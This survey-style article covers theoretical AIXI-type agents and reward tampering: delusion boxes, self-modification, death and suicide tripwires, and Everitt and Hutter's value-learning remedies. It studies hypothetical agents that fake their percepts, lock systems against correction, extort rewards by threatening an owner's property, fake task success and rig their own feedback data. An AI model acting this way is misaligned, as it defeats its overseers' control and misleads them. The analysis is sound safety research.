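In one of these runs, KL-KSA found the reward dispenser early, ignored it and kept exploring. After 440 steps, it had discovered more than 90 percent of the maze. Its utility function prescribes this behavior, so nobody can use rewards to give the agent a task. An operator could try to make the desired work informative, but the agent would have no reason to continue once it could predict the results, which would happen soon in a power station that runs smoothly.

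An agent that avoids traps can still harm others, because a trap in this theory is a situation in which the agent can no longer learn. The agent would break a dam if it could learn more about the flow of water that way than by measuring the reservoir, and if it would survive intact. It would take the people in the valley into account only as sources of percepts.

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be best suited for an artificial general intelligence, because it alone behaves as its designers intended. Such an agent has no incentive to use the delusion box, but it is designed only to learn, and most people who build machines want them to do other things. Later agents such as BayesExp and Inq therefore use information gain to guide exploration and keep reward as the goal, which brings back the incentive to use the box.

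### Utility defined on the state of the world

Orseau told Muehlhauser that knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial utility function that an agent can't satisfy by faking its percepts, though he was not completely sure. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes another candidate. His agent infers a model of the world from its history, then computes its utility from the state of that model. He compares this with his concern for his dogs. His satisfaction depends on his belief that they are resting in the kitchen, out of sight, and not on anything he currently sees or hears. Blocking his senses would make him less able to look after them.

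Let $q$ be the program that best explains the history $h$, weighing simplicity against fit, and let $z$ be a possible history of its internal states. The utility is then the average over these state histories:

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z)$$

In one of Hibbard's examples, a hidden switch is on or off. It keeps its position for four steps and then takes a new one at random. A sensor shows the position, and the agent can make the sensor show anything. The agent has to guess the switch's next position, and its utility is 1 if the guess matches the switch and 0 otherwise.

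If the agent leaves the sensor alone, it can predict the switch on three steps out of four and has to guess on the fourth, for an average of 0.875. If it always overrides the sensor, it gets no information about the switch and averages 0.5, so it leaves the sensor alone. If the utility instead compared the guess with the sensor's display, the agent would override the sensor, because it could make the display match its guess every time and earn 1 per step.

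In Hibbard's other example, the agent's utility depends on a variable it cannot observe directly. The world has three on-off variables, $s$, $r$ and $v$. At each step, $r$ takes the previous value of $s$, and $v$ takes the previous value of $r$. With probability 0.99, $s$ becomes "on" if exactly one of $r$ and $v$ was on, and "off" otherwise. With probability 0.01, it takes the opposite value. The agent observes $s$ and $v$, and its utility is 1 whenever it names the current value of $r$.

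With working sensors, the agent can always do so, because $r$ is the value of $s$ that it saw one step earlier. If it overwrites its sensors, it has to extrapolate, and each unseen deviation can make its later guesses wrong. After 100 steps it would be right only about 66 percent of the time. Hibbard proves that the agent won't overwrite its sensors in this example, but he doesn't prove this in general.

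In both examples, the agent does not alter its observations because the world keeps changing at random and the agent needs accurate observations to track those changes. Hibbard notes that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model could predict everything and would place no extra value on further observation. It would neither gain nor lose anything by using the delusion box.

The agent's model also has to be accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair. Hibbard's agent learns its model during a training period, using a different utility function, before pursuing its real goal. But no known algorithm finds the best program for a given history, so the agent would have to rely on an approximation.

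Finding the relevant quantity inside the model is a harder problem. Designers have to write the utility function before the agent has learned a model, so they can't refer to the model's variables by name. In Hibbard's solution, they instead write a specification, such as a text description or a set of images, that the agent matches to the model after learning it. In the example with three variables, the specification is "the environment variable that is not observed", which fits only $r$. In other worlds it might fit several variables or none. If no variable fits, the agent fails or has to keep searching.

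Hibbard accepts that this method requires some prior knowledge of the environment, and expects designers of agents for the physical world to have it. AIXI's designer, however, assumes only that the environment is computable. AIXI's hypotheses are arbitrary programs, and two programs can produce the same percepts from completely different internal states. A utility function for AIXI would have to locate the same quantity in every program.

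A specification can also match the wrong variable in the agent's model. Hibbard suggests a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy. Suppose the agent learns about his health mainly from a medical monitor. The agent's model might then contain one variable for his health and another for the monitor's display. If the two agreed throughout the training period, a specification based on examples from that period would fit both. An agent that applied the specification to the display would tamper with the monitor while keeping its own sensors working properly.

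## Agents that can rewrite or end themselves

Orseau and Ring (2011), in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, study agents similar to AIXI that can change their own code, whereas a delusion box changes only an agent's percepts. The environment can read the agent's code and respond to changes, for example by rewarding the agent for making one, but it cannot write to the code.

### The Simpleton Gambit

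Orseau and Ring use this set-up to introduce the Simpleton Gambit, an offer of very high reward to an agent if it agrees to become stupid. In the version in the LessWrong forum's encyclopedia entry *Simpleton Gambit*, the reward is higher than anything the agent could get otherwise, but after accepting, the agent can take only one default action. The forum post *Universal agents and utility functions* calls the offer a Faustian deal.

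Suppose an agent earns 0.5 per step by its own efforts, and the offer is a reward of 1 at every future step. AIXI accepts if it believes the offer, because no policy can earn more than 1 per step and AIXI values intelligence only for the rewards it brings.

Suppose the agent assigns probability $P$ to the offer being genuine, and that a simpleton without the payment earns nothing. Accepting is worth $P$ per step and refusing is worth 0.5, so the agent accepts when $P$ is above 0.5. Accepting a false offer is a permanent mistake, because a simpleton can't undo the change. A delusion box that fails does much less harm, since the agent can reprogram it or go back to work.

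Orseau and Ring compare the same four types of agent as in their study of the delusion box. What the other three would do follows from their utility functions:

- The goal-seeking agent has no use for reward. It accepts if the deal brings about the percepts that meet its goal sooner than it could do so itself.
- The prediction-seeking agent accepts if its percepts will be constant afterwards and its default action includes the right prediction, because it will then never make another error.
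- The knowledge-seeking agent normally refuses. An agent that always takes the same action can't run experiments, so it would accept only if the environment then showed it more than it could discover for itself.

Accepting a genuine offer is correct by AIXI's own standard, but its designers lose out because they wanted the rewards to represent useful work.

### Three ways to value a future self

An agent might also change its goals without being paid to. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a general agent that plays chess through a text interface. Because of a bug, the interface also accepts commands, including one that replaces the agent's utility function with a function that always returns 1.

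The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that an intelligent system would not use such a command, because it is more likely to achieve its goals if its future self still pursues them. Everitt and colleagues show that this argument holds only for agents that evaluate the future in a particular way.

In their model, each action has two parts. One acts on the world, and the other selects the utility function $u_{t+1}$ that the agent will use at the next step. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the agent adds them up over time with a discount factor $\gamma$.

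Everitt and colleagues also consider an agent that selects its next policy directly. It has to select the policy by name, for instance as the text of a program, because there are always more policies than actions. For most purposes the two versions are equivalent, since every policy is optimal for some utility function, such as one that gives 1 whenever the latest action agrees with the policy. Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification, because a learning agent follows the same policy throughout, even though it responds differently as its history grows.

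An agent can evaluate an action in three ways:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Hedonistic:} \quad & \mathbb{E}_{\text{current}}\left[u_{t+1}(h_{t+1}) + \gamma\, u_{t+2}(h_{t+2}) + \gamma^2 u_{t+3}(h_{t+3}) + \dots\right] \\
\text{Ignorant:} \quad & \mathbb{E}_{\text{current}}\left[u_t(h_{t+1}) + \gamma\, u_t(h_{t+2}) + \gamma^2 u_t(h_{t+3}) + \dots\right] \\
\text{Realistic:} \quad & \mathbb{E}_{\text{future}}\left[u_t(h_{t+1}) + \gamma\, u_t(h_{t+2}) + \gamma^2 u_t(h_{t+3}) + \dots\right]
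\end{aligned}$$

The subscripts on $u$ show which utility function scores each step. The hedonistic agent uses the function it will have at that step, while the other two always use their present one. The subscript on $\mathbb{E}$ shows which policy the agent expects to follow. Under "current", the agent assumes that its present policy will choose every later action. Under "future", it correctly predicts that whatever policy it has installed by then will choose each action.

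In the chess example, suppose good play has an average utility of 0.6 per step and careless play 0.1, with $\gamma = 0.9$. After the command, every move has the maximum utility for the agent, so it has no reason to play well, and we can assume it plays carelessly. The command doesn't interfere with the current move.

| Agent | Value of keeping the utility function | Value of installing "always 1" |
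|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent gives the command because doing so guarantees a value of 10, the highest possible at this discount factor. Everitt and colleagues prove that installing such a function is optimal for every hedonistic agent. In the worst case, the agent then cares only about surviving to keep receiving its new utility, and it could be hard to stop.

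The ignorant agent is indifferent between two plans that differ only in the utility function they install, because it predicts the same actions and percepts for both and scores them with the same function. It might therefore install any utility function, or accidentally damage its own circuits. Agents designed on the dualistic assumption are typically ignorant in this sense, and AIXI's formula also rests on the assumption that the same maximisation will select every later action.

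The realistic agent expects careless play after the command. It earns 0.6 for the current move and 0.1 for each later one, a total of only 1.5.

The general proof uses the same comparison. Suppose an optimal realistic agent considers installing a policy that would act badly after some possible percept, as judged by its present utility function. Keeping its present policy would yield more utility after that percept and no less after any other. Since the agent gives every percept a positive probability, keeping its policy has a strictly higher expected value, and the agent rejects the change. Any policy it does install must act as well as the original, so the same argument applies at every later step.

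The agent may still rewrite itself in harmless ways. It could install a faster program with the same behaviour, a utility function with all values halved, or even a policy that would act badly in situations that its own actions never lead to. Hibbard proved in 2012 that some optimal policy never modifies itself, but ignorant agents also have such a policy. Everitt and colleagues' theorem is stronger because it covers every optimal policy of a realistic agent.

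The theorem assumes that percepts don't depend on what the agent does to itself. The Simpleton Gambit violates this assumption, because the environment reads the agent's code and rewards the agent for changing it. A realistic agent whose utility is the latest reward would accept a genuine offer, since becoming a simpleton with a reward of 1 per step has the maximum value of 10 under the agent's present utility function. Realistic evaluation also doesn't stop an agent from tampering with its percepts, for example by using a delusion box.

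An agent that protects its utility function also protects any errors in it, so it would resist its designers' attempts to correct them. Designers might also add random actions or Thompson sampling because a Bayesian agent explores too little by itself. Everitt and colleagues point out that the added exploration usually lowers the agent's expected utility, so a realistic agent may modify itself to stop exploring.

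### Small errors in planning

The guarantee also requires an agent that always finds the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, examine an agent whose action may fall short of the best one by up to $\varepsilon$ in expected value. They show that from step $t$ onwards, such an agent may lose as much as

$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

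compared with the best it could have done, up to a constant factor. The second term is the maximum value, so eventually the agent can lose everything.

The loss grows because the agent judges distant damage by its discounted value. At the first step, the agent might install a policy that acts perfectly until step $t$ and badly afterwards. Damage of $L$, measured at step $t$, counts as only $\gamma^{\,t-1}L$ at the first step, which is within the permitted error when $t$ is large. An agent that couldn't modify itself would reevaluate its options at step $t$ by its original utility function and avoid the damage.

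Heavier discounting makes the deterioration faster. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and an error of 0.01, which is a thousandth of the maximum value, the bound reaches the maximum after 67 steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and an error of the same relative size, it takes 689 steps.

Errors in the agent's knowledge are less dangerous. Tětek and colleagues show that a perfect planner whose utility function is off by at most $\varepsilon$ per step can lose at most about $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. If $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, that is 0.2 out of a possible 10. A perfect planner whose probabilities for the next percept are off by 0.01 can lose up to about 1.65. Neither loss grows with time, because such an agent never installs a policy that looks worse to it, and its knowledge is almost correct.

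These are worst cases that assume the agent can make any change to itself at any time. But Leike and Hutter's limit-computable version of AIXI relies on this kind of planning error. Letting $\varepsilon$ shrink over the agent's life wouldn't restore the guarantee, because the error allowed at the first step is enough for the agent to install a faulty policy.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a stricter agent that changes its code only after proving that the change is beneficial. Orseau told Muehlhauser that he liked the design but thought it was not formalised enough. He also doubted its speed, because it has to search both for possible changes and for a proof that each one is beneficial.

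Logic also limits how well an agent can judge changes to itself. *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) explains that a system with too much power to reason about itself becomes inconsistent, so its agent may approve obviously bad changes, while an agent whose system has too little power can't approve even obviously good ones. For example, a consistent system of arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so an agent that reasons in such a system can't prove that a successor with the same rules will never "prove" something false.

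### Missing probability as death

Ring and Orseau also consider environments that can write to the agent's program, which makes the agent mortal because the environment can destroy it. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, find a form of death that needs no such addition. The universal prior is a semimeasure, so its probabilities for the next percept can sum to less than 1. The shortfall after an action is

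$$L_\nu(h_t, a_t) = 1 - \sum_{e_t} \nu(e_t \mid h_t, a_t)$$

The probabilities that a semimeasure assigns to the possible next percepts can sum to less than one. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies. A policy chooses each action from a history that ends in a percept, so if no percept arrives, the agent never acts again.

Every policy provably has the same value in this model as in a more familiar one, where a dead agent receives a special percept with a reward of 0 at every later step. AIXI therefore behaves as if death had a reward of 0, although its definition doesn't specify one.

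The consequences depend on the range of the rewards. For example, an agent at a cliff with ten steps left receives 0.5 per step if it stays and certainly dies if it jumps. Staying is worth 5 and jumping 0, so the agent stays. If every reward is reduced by 1, staying is worth −5 and jumping is still worth 0, so the agent jumps.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, subtracting a constant from every reward never changes the agent's choice, because it lowers every policy's total reward by the same amount. Here a dead agent receives no rewards, so the subtraction doesn't lower its total. If the designers included an explicit death state and lowered its reward as well, jumping would be worth −10 and the agent would stay.

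Martin and colleagues prove both cases for an agent that knows the true environment. With non-negative rewards, the agent avoids certain death if at least one other action has positive value. With negative rewards, it chooses certain death whenever it can.

Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards might serve as a tripwire. An agent with negative rewards would try to destroy itself once it was competent enough, instead of improving itself until it became a threat. Its designers wouldn't have to specify or enforce a shutdown condition. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that a suicidal agent is itself dangerous, and that it would be difficult to give it a relatively safe way to destroy itself.

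### Why survival makes AIXI confident

An agent that doesn't know its environment has to estimate the risk of death from experience, but it only gains experience while alive. Suppose the true environment kills the agent with probability 0.1 at every step. The agent's class of possible environments also contains a twin that gives the same percepts in the same proportions but never kills. At the start, the agent gives the deadly environment 99 times the weight of its twin.

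Each percept is 0.9 times as probable in the deadly environment as in its twin, because the agent might have died instead. After $n$ steps, the ratio of the deadly environment's weight to the twin's is $99 \times 0.9^n$. The twin's weight is larger after 44 steps. After 100 steps, the twin has 99.7 percent of the combined weight, and the agent puts its risk of dying at the next step at about 0.03 percent, although the true risk is still 10 percent.

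Only the agent's death could count as evidence against the twin, and a dead agent doesn't update its beliefs. Martin and colleagues prove that the ratio can only fall, and that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death goes to zero along the path it takes, even if the true environment is dangerous. The agent believes itself safer as it survives more danger, so its behaviour diverges from that of an agent that knows the risk.

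This applies only to risks the agent takes. If staying away from a cliff is safe and jumping is certainly fatal, an agent with positive rewards never jumps. The deadly environment and its twin then predict the same percepts, so their weights don't change, and the agent can go on believing that a jump would kill it. Martin and colleagues conclude that AIXI learns that it will live forever, but may still believe that some actions would kill it.

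The same effect weakens the proposed tripwire. An agent that tried to destroy itself and failed would give more weight to environments where such attempts don't work.

### Missing probability as ignorance

The universal prior loses probability because some programs stop producing output. Wyeth and Hutter write in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that they know of no strong argument that this loss tends to match a real chance of death. An agent can also expect its own destruction without any missing probability. Orseau gave Muehlhauser the example of an anvil falling on the agent's body. If the body counts as part of the environment, the agent can predict that no information or reward will reach it afterwards.

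Wyeth and Hutter propose that missing probability can equally well represent ignorance. On this view, a semimeasure is an incomplete description that many ordinary probability distributions satisfy. These distributions form a credal set, which contains every distribution that gives each event at least the probability the semimeasure gives it.

Suppose again that a 1 comes next with probability 0.5 and a 0 with probability 0.3, so 0.2 is missing. The credal set contains every distribution in which a 1 has a probability between 0.5 and 0.7 and a 0 has the rest. If a 1 has utility 10 and a 0 has utility 4, the expected utility could be anything from 7 to 8.2.

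The Choquet integral, which Gustave Choquet introduced in 1954, selects one number from this range. For a non-negative utility function $u$ it is

$$\int_0^\infty \nu(u \ge b)\, db$$

where $\nu(u \ge b)$ is the probability that the utility is at least $b$. In the example, the utility is at least 4 whichever symbol comes next, so this probability is 1 for every $b$ up to 4. Between 4 and 10 it is 0.5, because only a 1 has so high a utility. Above 10 it is 0. The integral is therefore $4 \times 1 + 6 \times 0.5 = 7$, the lowest value in the range. In general, the Choquet integral gives the missing probability to the worst outcome that remains possible.

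The last column of this table shows what happens when one subtracts 10 from both utilities:

| Treatment of the missing 0.2 | Utilities 10 and 4 | Utilities 0 and −6 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, with utility 0 | 6.2 | −1.8 |
| Solomonoff normalisation | 7.75 | −2.25 |
| Choquet integral | 7 | −3 |

The Choquet integral and the normalised value both fall by 10, while the value with death falls by only 8. Subtracting a constant therefore doesn't change which action looks best under the first two measures.

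Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral equals the standard value if no reward is negative and 0 is one of the possible rewards. The worst continuation then has a reward of 0 at every step, the same as death. The two treatments differ when the lowest reward isn't 0. If the agent at the cliff receives rewards between −1 and 0, the worst continuation after jumping has a reward of −1 at every step. Jumping is then worth −10 and staying −5, so the agent stays and the tripwire no longer works.

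Ignorance can also make the agent more willing to take risks. In Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each use of action 2 has a probability of one half of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Successive steps have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always taking action 1 has a value of 1. If the end of the interaction means death, always taking action 2 has a value of only 2/3. With the Choquet integral, its value is 4/3, because the lowest reward in this environment is 1 and the agent assumes it will receive at least that much. The agent therefore chooses action 2, which is a serious mistake if the interaction really does end.

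Wyeth and Hutter say that viewing missing probability as ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst. They suggest a philosophically justified form of normalisation might be better.

### Utility functions beyond reward

The choice between the death and ignorance interpretations becomes unavoidable when AIXI maximises something other than a sum of rewards. Wyeth and Hutter define a version of AIXI for any continuous utility function over histories, whether or not the percepts contain rewards. A utility function is continuous if a long enough beginning of a history almost completely determines its utility, as is the case for discounted sums of reward.

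Without continuity, there may be no best policy. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, the agent can press a button once for a reward of $1 - 1/t$, where $t$ is the step at which it presses. Waiting one more step before pressing always gives a slightly larger reward, but an agent that waits forever gets no reward.

If missing probability means death, the designers must assign a utility to every history, whether it is complete or breaks off. They can therefore set the value of death directly. For example, they could score a broken-off history as if it had continued with a reward of 0.5 per step. An agent that expected to earn 0.5 per step would then be indifferent between living and dying. A Choquet integral generally cannot represent such preferences, because it always gives a broken-off history the utility of its worst continuation. Under the ignorance view, the designers only need to score complete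 histories.

The Choquet integral also has a computational advantage. An approximation of the universal prior gradually finds the programs that print a given history. Until it finds them, the Choquet integral counts their probability towards the worst outcome, so each discovery never lowers the estimate. Wyeth and Hutter prove that, if the utility function is continuous, non-negative and itself approximable from below, a program can therefore approximate from below both the agent's value and the highest value that any policy achieves.

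If missing probability is treated as the probability of death and some rewards are negative, this is no longer true in general. Finding that the agent is more likely to survive may lower the estimate, because survival then brings more negative rewards.

The result doesn't bring AIXI closer to being computable, because Leike and Hutter's approximation needs only limit-computable values, a weaker condition. But Wyeth and Hutter note that approximation from below can help to prove that AIXItl, which limits program length and computing time, converges to AIXI. Convergence also depends on the strength of AIXItl's proof system.

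## Learning the goal from evidence

Wyeth and Hutter's 2025 version of AIXI can maximise any continuous utility function over histories, but someone still has to write that function. Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) proposed an alternative called value learning, in which the agent starts out uncertain about its utility function. It considers many candidates, treats its percepts as evidence about which one is right, and tries to maximise that one. Such an agent can fail in a new way, by tampering with the evidence about its goal.

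*The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) compares this approach with two simpler ones: a reward function written in advance and a human who gives rewards. The agents in the paper predict with a mixture of environments, as AIXI does, but the environment may include parts of the agent that its actions can change, such as its reward function.

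### A measure of misalignment

Designers care about the state of the world, but an agent sees only its history. To compare their goals, Everitt and Hutter first translate the designer's utility function into a function of histories, $u^*(h)$. It gives each history the utility that the designer can expect, given that history. They then rescale $u^*$ and the agent's utility function $u$ so that each has an average of 0 and an average square of 1. This removes differences that don't affect any choice, such as one function being twice as large as the other. The misalignment of an agent with policy $\pi$ in the true environment $\mu$ is the expected difference that remains:

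$$\mathbb{E}_\mu^\pi\, \big|\,u^*(h) - u(h)\,\big|$$

Suppose a cleaning robot has two equally likely histories. In one it cleans the room and receives a reward of 0.5, and in the other it covers its camera and receives 1. The designer's utility is 1 if the room is clean and 0 otherwise. The room is clean with probability 0.9 after the first history and 0.1 after the second.

| History | Designer's utility | Agent's utility | Designer's, rescaled | Agent's, rescaled | Difference |
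|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans the room | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Covers the camera | 0.1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |

The misalignment is 2, the largest possible value. With two equally likely histories, rescaling preserves only their order, so the result is always 0 or 2. Adding a third equally likely history, in which the robot stands idle, allows values in between. If idling has a utility of 0.5 for the designer and 0 for the agent, the misalignment falls to about 1.63, because both prefer cleaning to idling.

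Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent's expected utility for its designer is at least its expected utility by its own standard, minus the misalignment. A capable agent with low misalignment is therefore useful. High misalignment removes this guarantee but doesn't prove that the agent does harm. They observed in 2018 that most AI systems had poorly aligned reward functions but were still useful, because the systems weren't capable enough to exploit those functions. Nobody can calculate the misalignment of a real agent, since that would require knowing both the true environment and the designer's exact utility function.

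### A reward function written in advance

To find sources of misalignment, Everitt and Hutter draw a diagram of everything that influences the agent's reward. For each part, they ask whether it could be wrong from the start and whether the agent could change it.

In the simplest set-up, the designer writes a reward function that converts the agent's observations into rewards, and never corrects it. Everitt and Hutter imagine a program that manages a computer system and receives rewards for keeping it fast and secure. The program detects that one variable in memory always matches its reward. It sets this variable far above the normal range, then encrypts the whole system so that nobody can lower it.

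Designing the reward function to punish tampering doesn't help, because an agent that maximises the rewards it receives could replace that function as well. Everitt and Hutter instead propose simulation optimisation, which changes what the agent maximises:

$$\sum_k \gamma^k r_k \quad \text{becomes} \quad \sum_k \gamma^k R_t(a_1 o_1 \dots a_k o_k)$$

Here $R_t$ is the agent's current reward function, at step $t$. The agent predicts the actions and observations that would follow from a plan and scores them with $R_t$, regardless of what reward it would receive. Suppose honest administration scores 0.8 per step and a locked system scores 0. Overwriting the variable would bring a reward of 1 or more, but $R_t$ still scores it 0, so the agent keeps working.

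This method requires an agent that predicts observations separately from rewards, which an agent with a model of its environment can do. Everitt and Hutter don't know how a model-free agent could do this. Whether the agent also protects its reward function from later changes depends on whether it evaluates its future realistically, in the sense of the previous section.

The agent can still tamper with its observations. For example, a surveillance system rewarded for low crime might black out its cameras. A more capable agent might build a second set of sensors and limbs, use these to pursue its own plans, and feed reassuring data to its original sensors. Everitt and Hutter address this second danger with action-observation grounding, which means the agent compares only policies that choose its original actions based on its original observations.

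AIXI satisfies this condition by definition, but a practical approximation might not. Grounding also doesn't prevent the agent from using its original actions to cover its original camera.

None of these remedies corrects a badly chosen reward function. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent found that it could score more points by circling through the same targets and crashing into other boats than by finishing the race.

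### A human who hands out rewards

If a human gives the rewards directly, the designer doesn't have to write a reward function, but the agent can influence the human. In Everitt and Hutter's example, a household robot receives its rewards through a secure remote control that works only with its owner's fingerprint. The robot takes the owner's vinyl records hostage and breaks one whenever the reward is below the maximum.

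Simulation optimisation is of little use when a human provides the rewards, because the machine contains no reward function for the agent to consult. The agent would have to infer one from the rewards, which may be corrupt. Grounding doesn't help either, since the human judges by their own observations, which can be misleading. In one experiment, an agent that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand so that it only looked as if it were holding the object.

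Everitt and Hutter trace the difficulty to a result in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017). Even under strong assumptions, an agent often can't tell from rewards alone whether it is in a good situation or a bad one in which the reward signal is corrupt. Without further assumptions, no agent can be sure of doing well.

For example, suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 in either of two rooms, but it does something useful in only one of them. In the other, the reward sensor is stuck at 1. If the agent spends a fraction $p$ of its time in the first room, its true reward per step is $p$ if that room is the useful one and $1-p$ if it isn't. In the worse of these two cases, its true reward is at most 0.5 per step, while an agent that knew the right room would earn 1. More experience or computing power wouldn't help, because the agent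 receives the same rewards whichever room is useful.

### Reward as evidence about utility

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, present a value learner that uses an ordinary reward signal as its evidence. In their setup, the agent takes a single action $a$ and receives a single reward $r$. The action leads to a state $s$, which includes the condition of the agent's sensors. The reward is the true utility of $s$ if the sensors work, but it may be something else if the agent has tampered with them.

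The agent has two sets of beliefs:

- $B(s \mid a)$ and $B(r \mid s)$ are its predictions of the next state and of the reward it will receive there. They take the effects of tampering into account.
- $C(u)$ is the weight it gives to each candidate utility function $u$. When it receives reward $r$ in state $s$, it discards every candidate with $u(s) \ne r$ and rescales the other weights.

The value of an action is the utility the agent expects after this update:

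$$V(a) = \sum_s B(s \mid a) \sum_r B(r \mid s) \sum_u C(u \mid s, r)\, u(s)$$

An agent that simply maximises this value still tampers. In one of the paper's examples, a chess-playing agent can either reach a neutral position or lose. Both of its candidate utility functions give the neutral position a utility of 0. Losing has a utility of −1 under $u_1$, which has weight 2/3, and 1 under $u_2$, which has weight 1/3.

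The agent can lose on purpose and make its sensor report a reward of 1. This reward contradicts $u_1$, so the agent rules out $u_1$ and becomes certain of $u_2$, under which losing is worth 1. The plan is therefore worth 1, while the neutral position is worth 0. The agent manipulates its evidence to favor a goal that is easier to achieve.

This happens in general, because every candidate that remains after the update gives the state a utility of $r$. Their average is therefore also $r$, whatever their weights, and $V(a)$ is the expected reward. A plain value learner of this kind behaves exactly like an agent that maximises reward.

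Everitt and Hutter remove the incentive by restricting the agent's actions. The candidates imply their own prediction of the reward, $C(r \mid s)$, which is the total weight of those with $u(s) = r$. This prediction doesn't take tampering into account. An action is permitted only if, in every state it might lead to, both sets of beliefs predict each reward with the same probability:

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

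| Action | Reward predicted by $B$ | Reward predicted by $C$ | Value without the constraint | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral position, sensor works | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Lose, sensor works | −1 (2/3) or 1 (1/3) | −1 (2/3) or 1 (1/3) | −1/3 | Yes |
| Lose, sensor stuck at 1 | 1 | −1 (2/3) or 1 (1/3) | 1 | No |

For a permitted action, one can replace $B(r \mid s)$ with $C(r \mid s)$ in the average of the updated weights:

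$$\sum_r B(r \mid s)\, C(u \mid s, r) = \sum_r C(r \mid s)\, C(u \mid s, r) = C(u)$$

The agent therefore can't expect a permitted action to shift its beliefs about the goal in any particular direction. The value of the action reduces to

$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\, C(u)\, u(s)$$

The reward no longer appears in this formula, so the agent gains nothing by changing the reward. In the example, it chooses the neutral position. It can still learn, because the reward it receives changes the weights. If it lost with a working sensor and received −1, it would become certain of $u_1$.

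An ordinary Bayesian agent doesn't need this constraint, because its average belief after a percept always equals its belief before it. The chess agent can violate this rule only because $C$ leaves out the tampering that $B$ predicts.

Designers don't have to list the actions that count as tampering, or recognise a damaged sensor in the agent's model of the world. But the result depends on several assumptions:

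- The two sets of beliefs must agree in every state where the sensors work. Everitt and Hutter suggest calculating $C$ from $B$ with the help of a few states in which the sensors are known to work.
- The agent must have at least one permitted action.
- The sensors must keep working unless the agent deliberately interferes with them. The constraint allows some harmless-looking changes, such as fixing the sensor at 0 in the neutral position, and the agent merely has no incentive to make them.
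- The candidates must not place value on the tampering itself. One candidate might define utility as whatever the sensor reports, and no reward could ever refute it.

These assumptions let the agent avoid the problem of the two rooms, where a sensor was corrupt from the start and nothing revealed it.

Everitt and Hutter tested the design in a toy world with 20 states and 10 candidate utility functions. A reward maximiser always chose a state in which its sensor reported the maximum of 3. The constrained agent derived $C$ almost exactly from two states with working sensors. Under most settings, the constraint permitted only actions that left the agent's sensors intact. The paper leaves open how to extend the proof to many steps and whether the agent still behaves well if $B$ and $C$ agree only approximately.

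### Evidence about other situations

The third set-up in Everitt and Hutter's 2018 report replaces the reward signal with richer data. A human supplies information about what they want while the agent is running, and a program called a reward predictor learns a reward function from it. The data may be demonstrations, comparisons between past events, or stories.

An agent that learns its goal from data may be able to corrupt that data. Everitt and Hutter describe a city government run by an AI that learns through a website what residents want. The AI discovers that it can submit preferences itself, and soon it approves all its own actions, including the act of approving them.

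Their main remedy is decoupled data, which is information about situations other than the current one. Suppose an agent can visit three rooms, and in each it receives a report on the value of all three. The reports in the first two rooms give the third room a value of 0, but the report in the third room gives it a value of 1. If at most one room distorts its reports, the third room must be worth 0. A plain reward signal doesn't allow this comparison, because it gives a room's value only while the agent is inside that room.

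Everitt and Hutter cite a theorem from the 2017 paper showing that sufficiently rich decoupled data makes it possible to infer the true utility function, even if some of the data is corrupt. How rich the data must be in practice is an open question. The 2017 paper also constructs an environment in which cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a human's actions, fails to prevent corruption.

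The agent's behaviour also depends on which data it uses to score its plans:

| Data used to score a plan | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Only the data received so far | No direct incentive to corrupt future data | Plans change whenever new data arrives |
| Also the future data expected under the plan | The agent anticipates corrections | The agent may plan to corrupt the data |
| The data that a fixed default policy would have produced | Corrupting the actual data doesn't improve the score | The default policy must produce useful data |

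An agent that uses only past data may steal even if it can predict that humans will object, because its reward predictor has not yet learned that stealing is wrong. If the agent also evaluates its future realistically, it has a reason to stop humans from supplying more data, since new data would change its goal.

An agent that includes expected future data would anticipate the objection and might not steal, but it might also falsify the data. In Everitt and Hutter's example, the true reward is always below 0.5, and the reward predictor always outputs the reward given in the data. With a discount factor of 0.9, an honest policy is worth less than 5, while one that always reports a reward of 1 for its own behaviour is worth 10.

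Everitt and Hutter suggest two ways to remove this incentive. One is to make the agent and the reward predictor a single Bayesian reasoner, which can't expect to shift its own beliefs in a chosen direction. The other keeps them separate but permits only policies that the agent doesn't expect to shift the predictor's beliefs, much like the constraint in the 2016 paper. In some cases no policy meets this condition, for instance when the agent can perfectly predict what the reward predictor will learn.

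An agent without a direct incentive to corrupt its data may still do so by accident and then keep doing it. Suppose one action changes the data so that repeating the action appears to give the maximum reward. If the agent takes this action once, it may repeat it forever. The agent can learn about the danger in advance from decoupled data, but one can always imagine an action that overwrites that evidence too.

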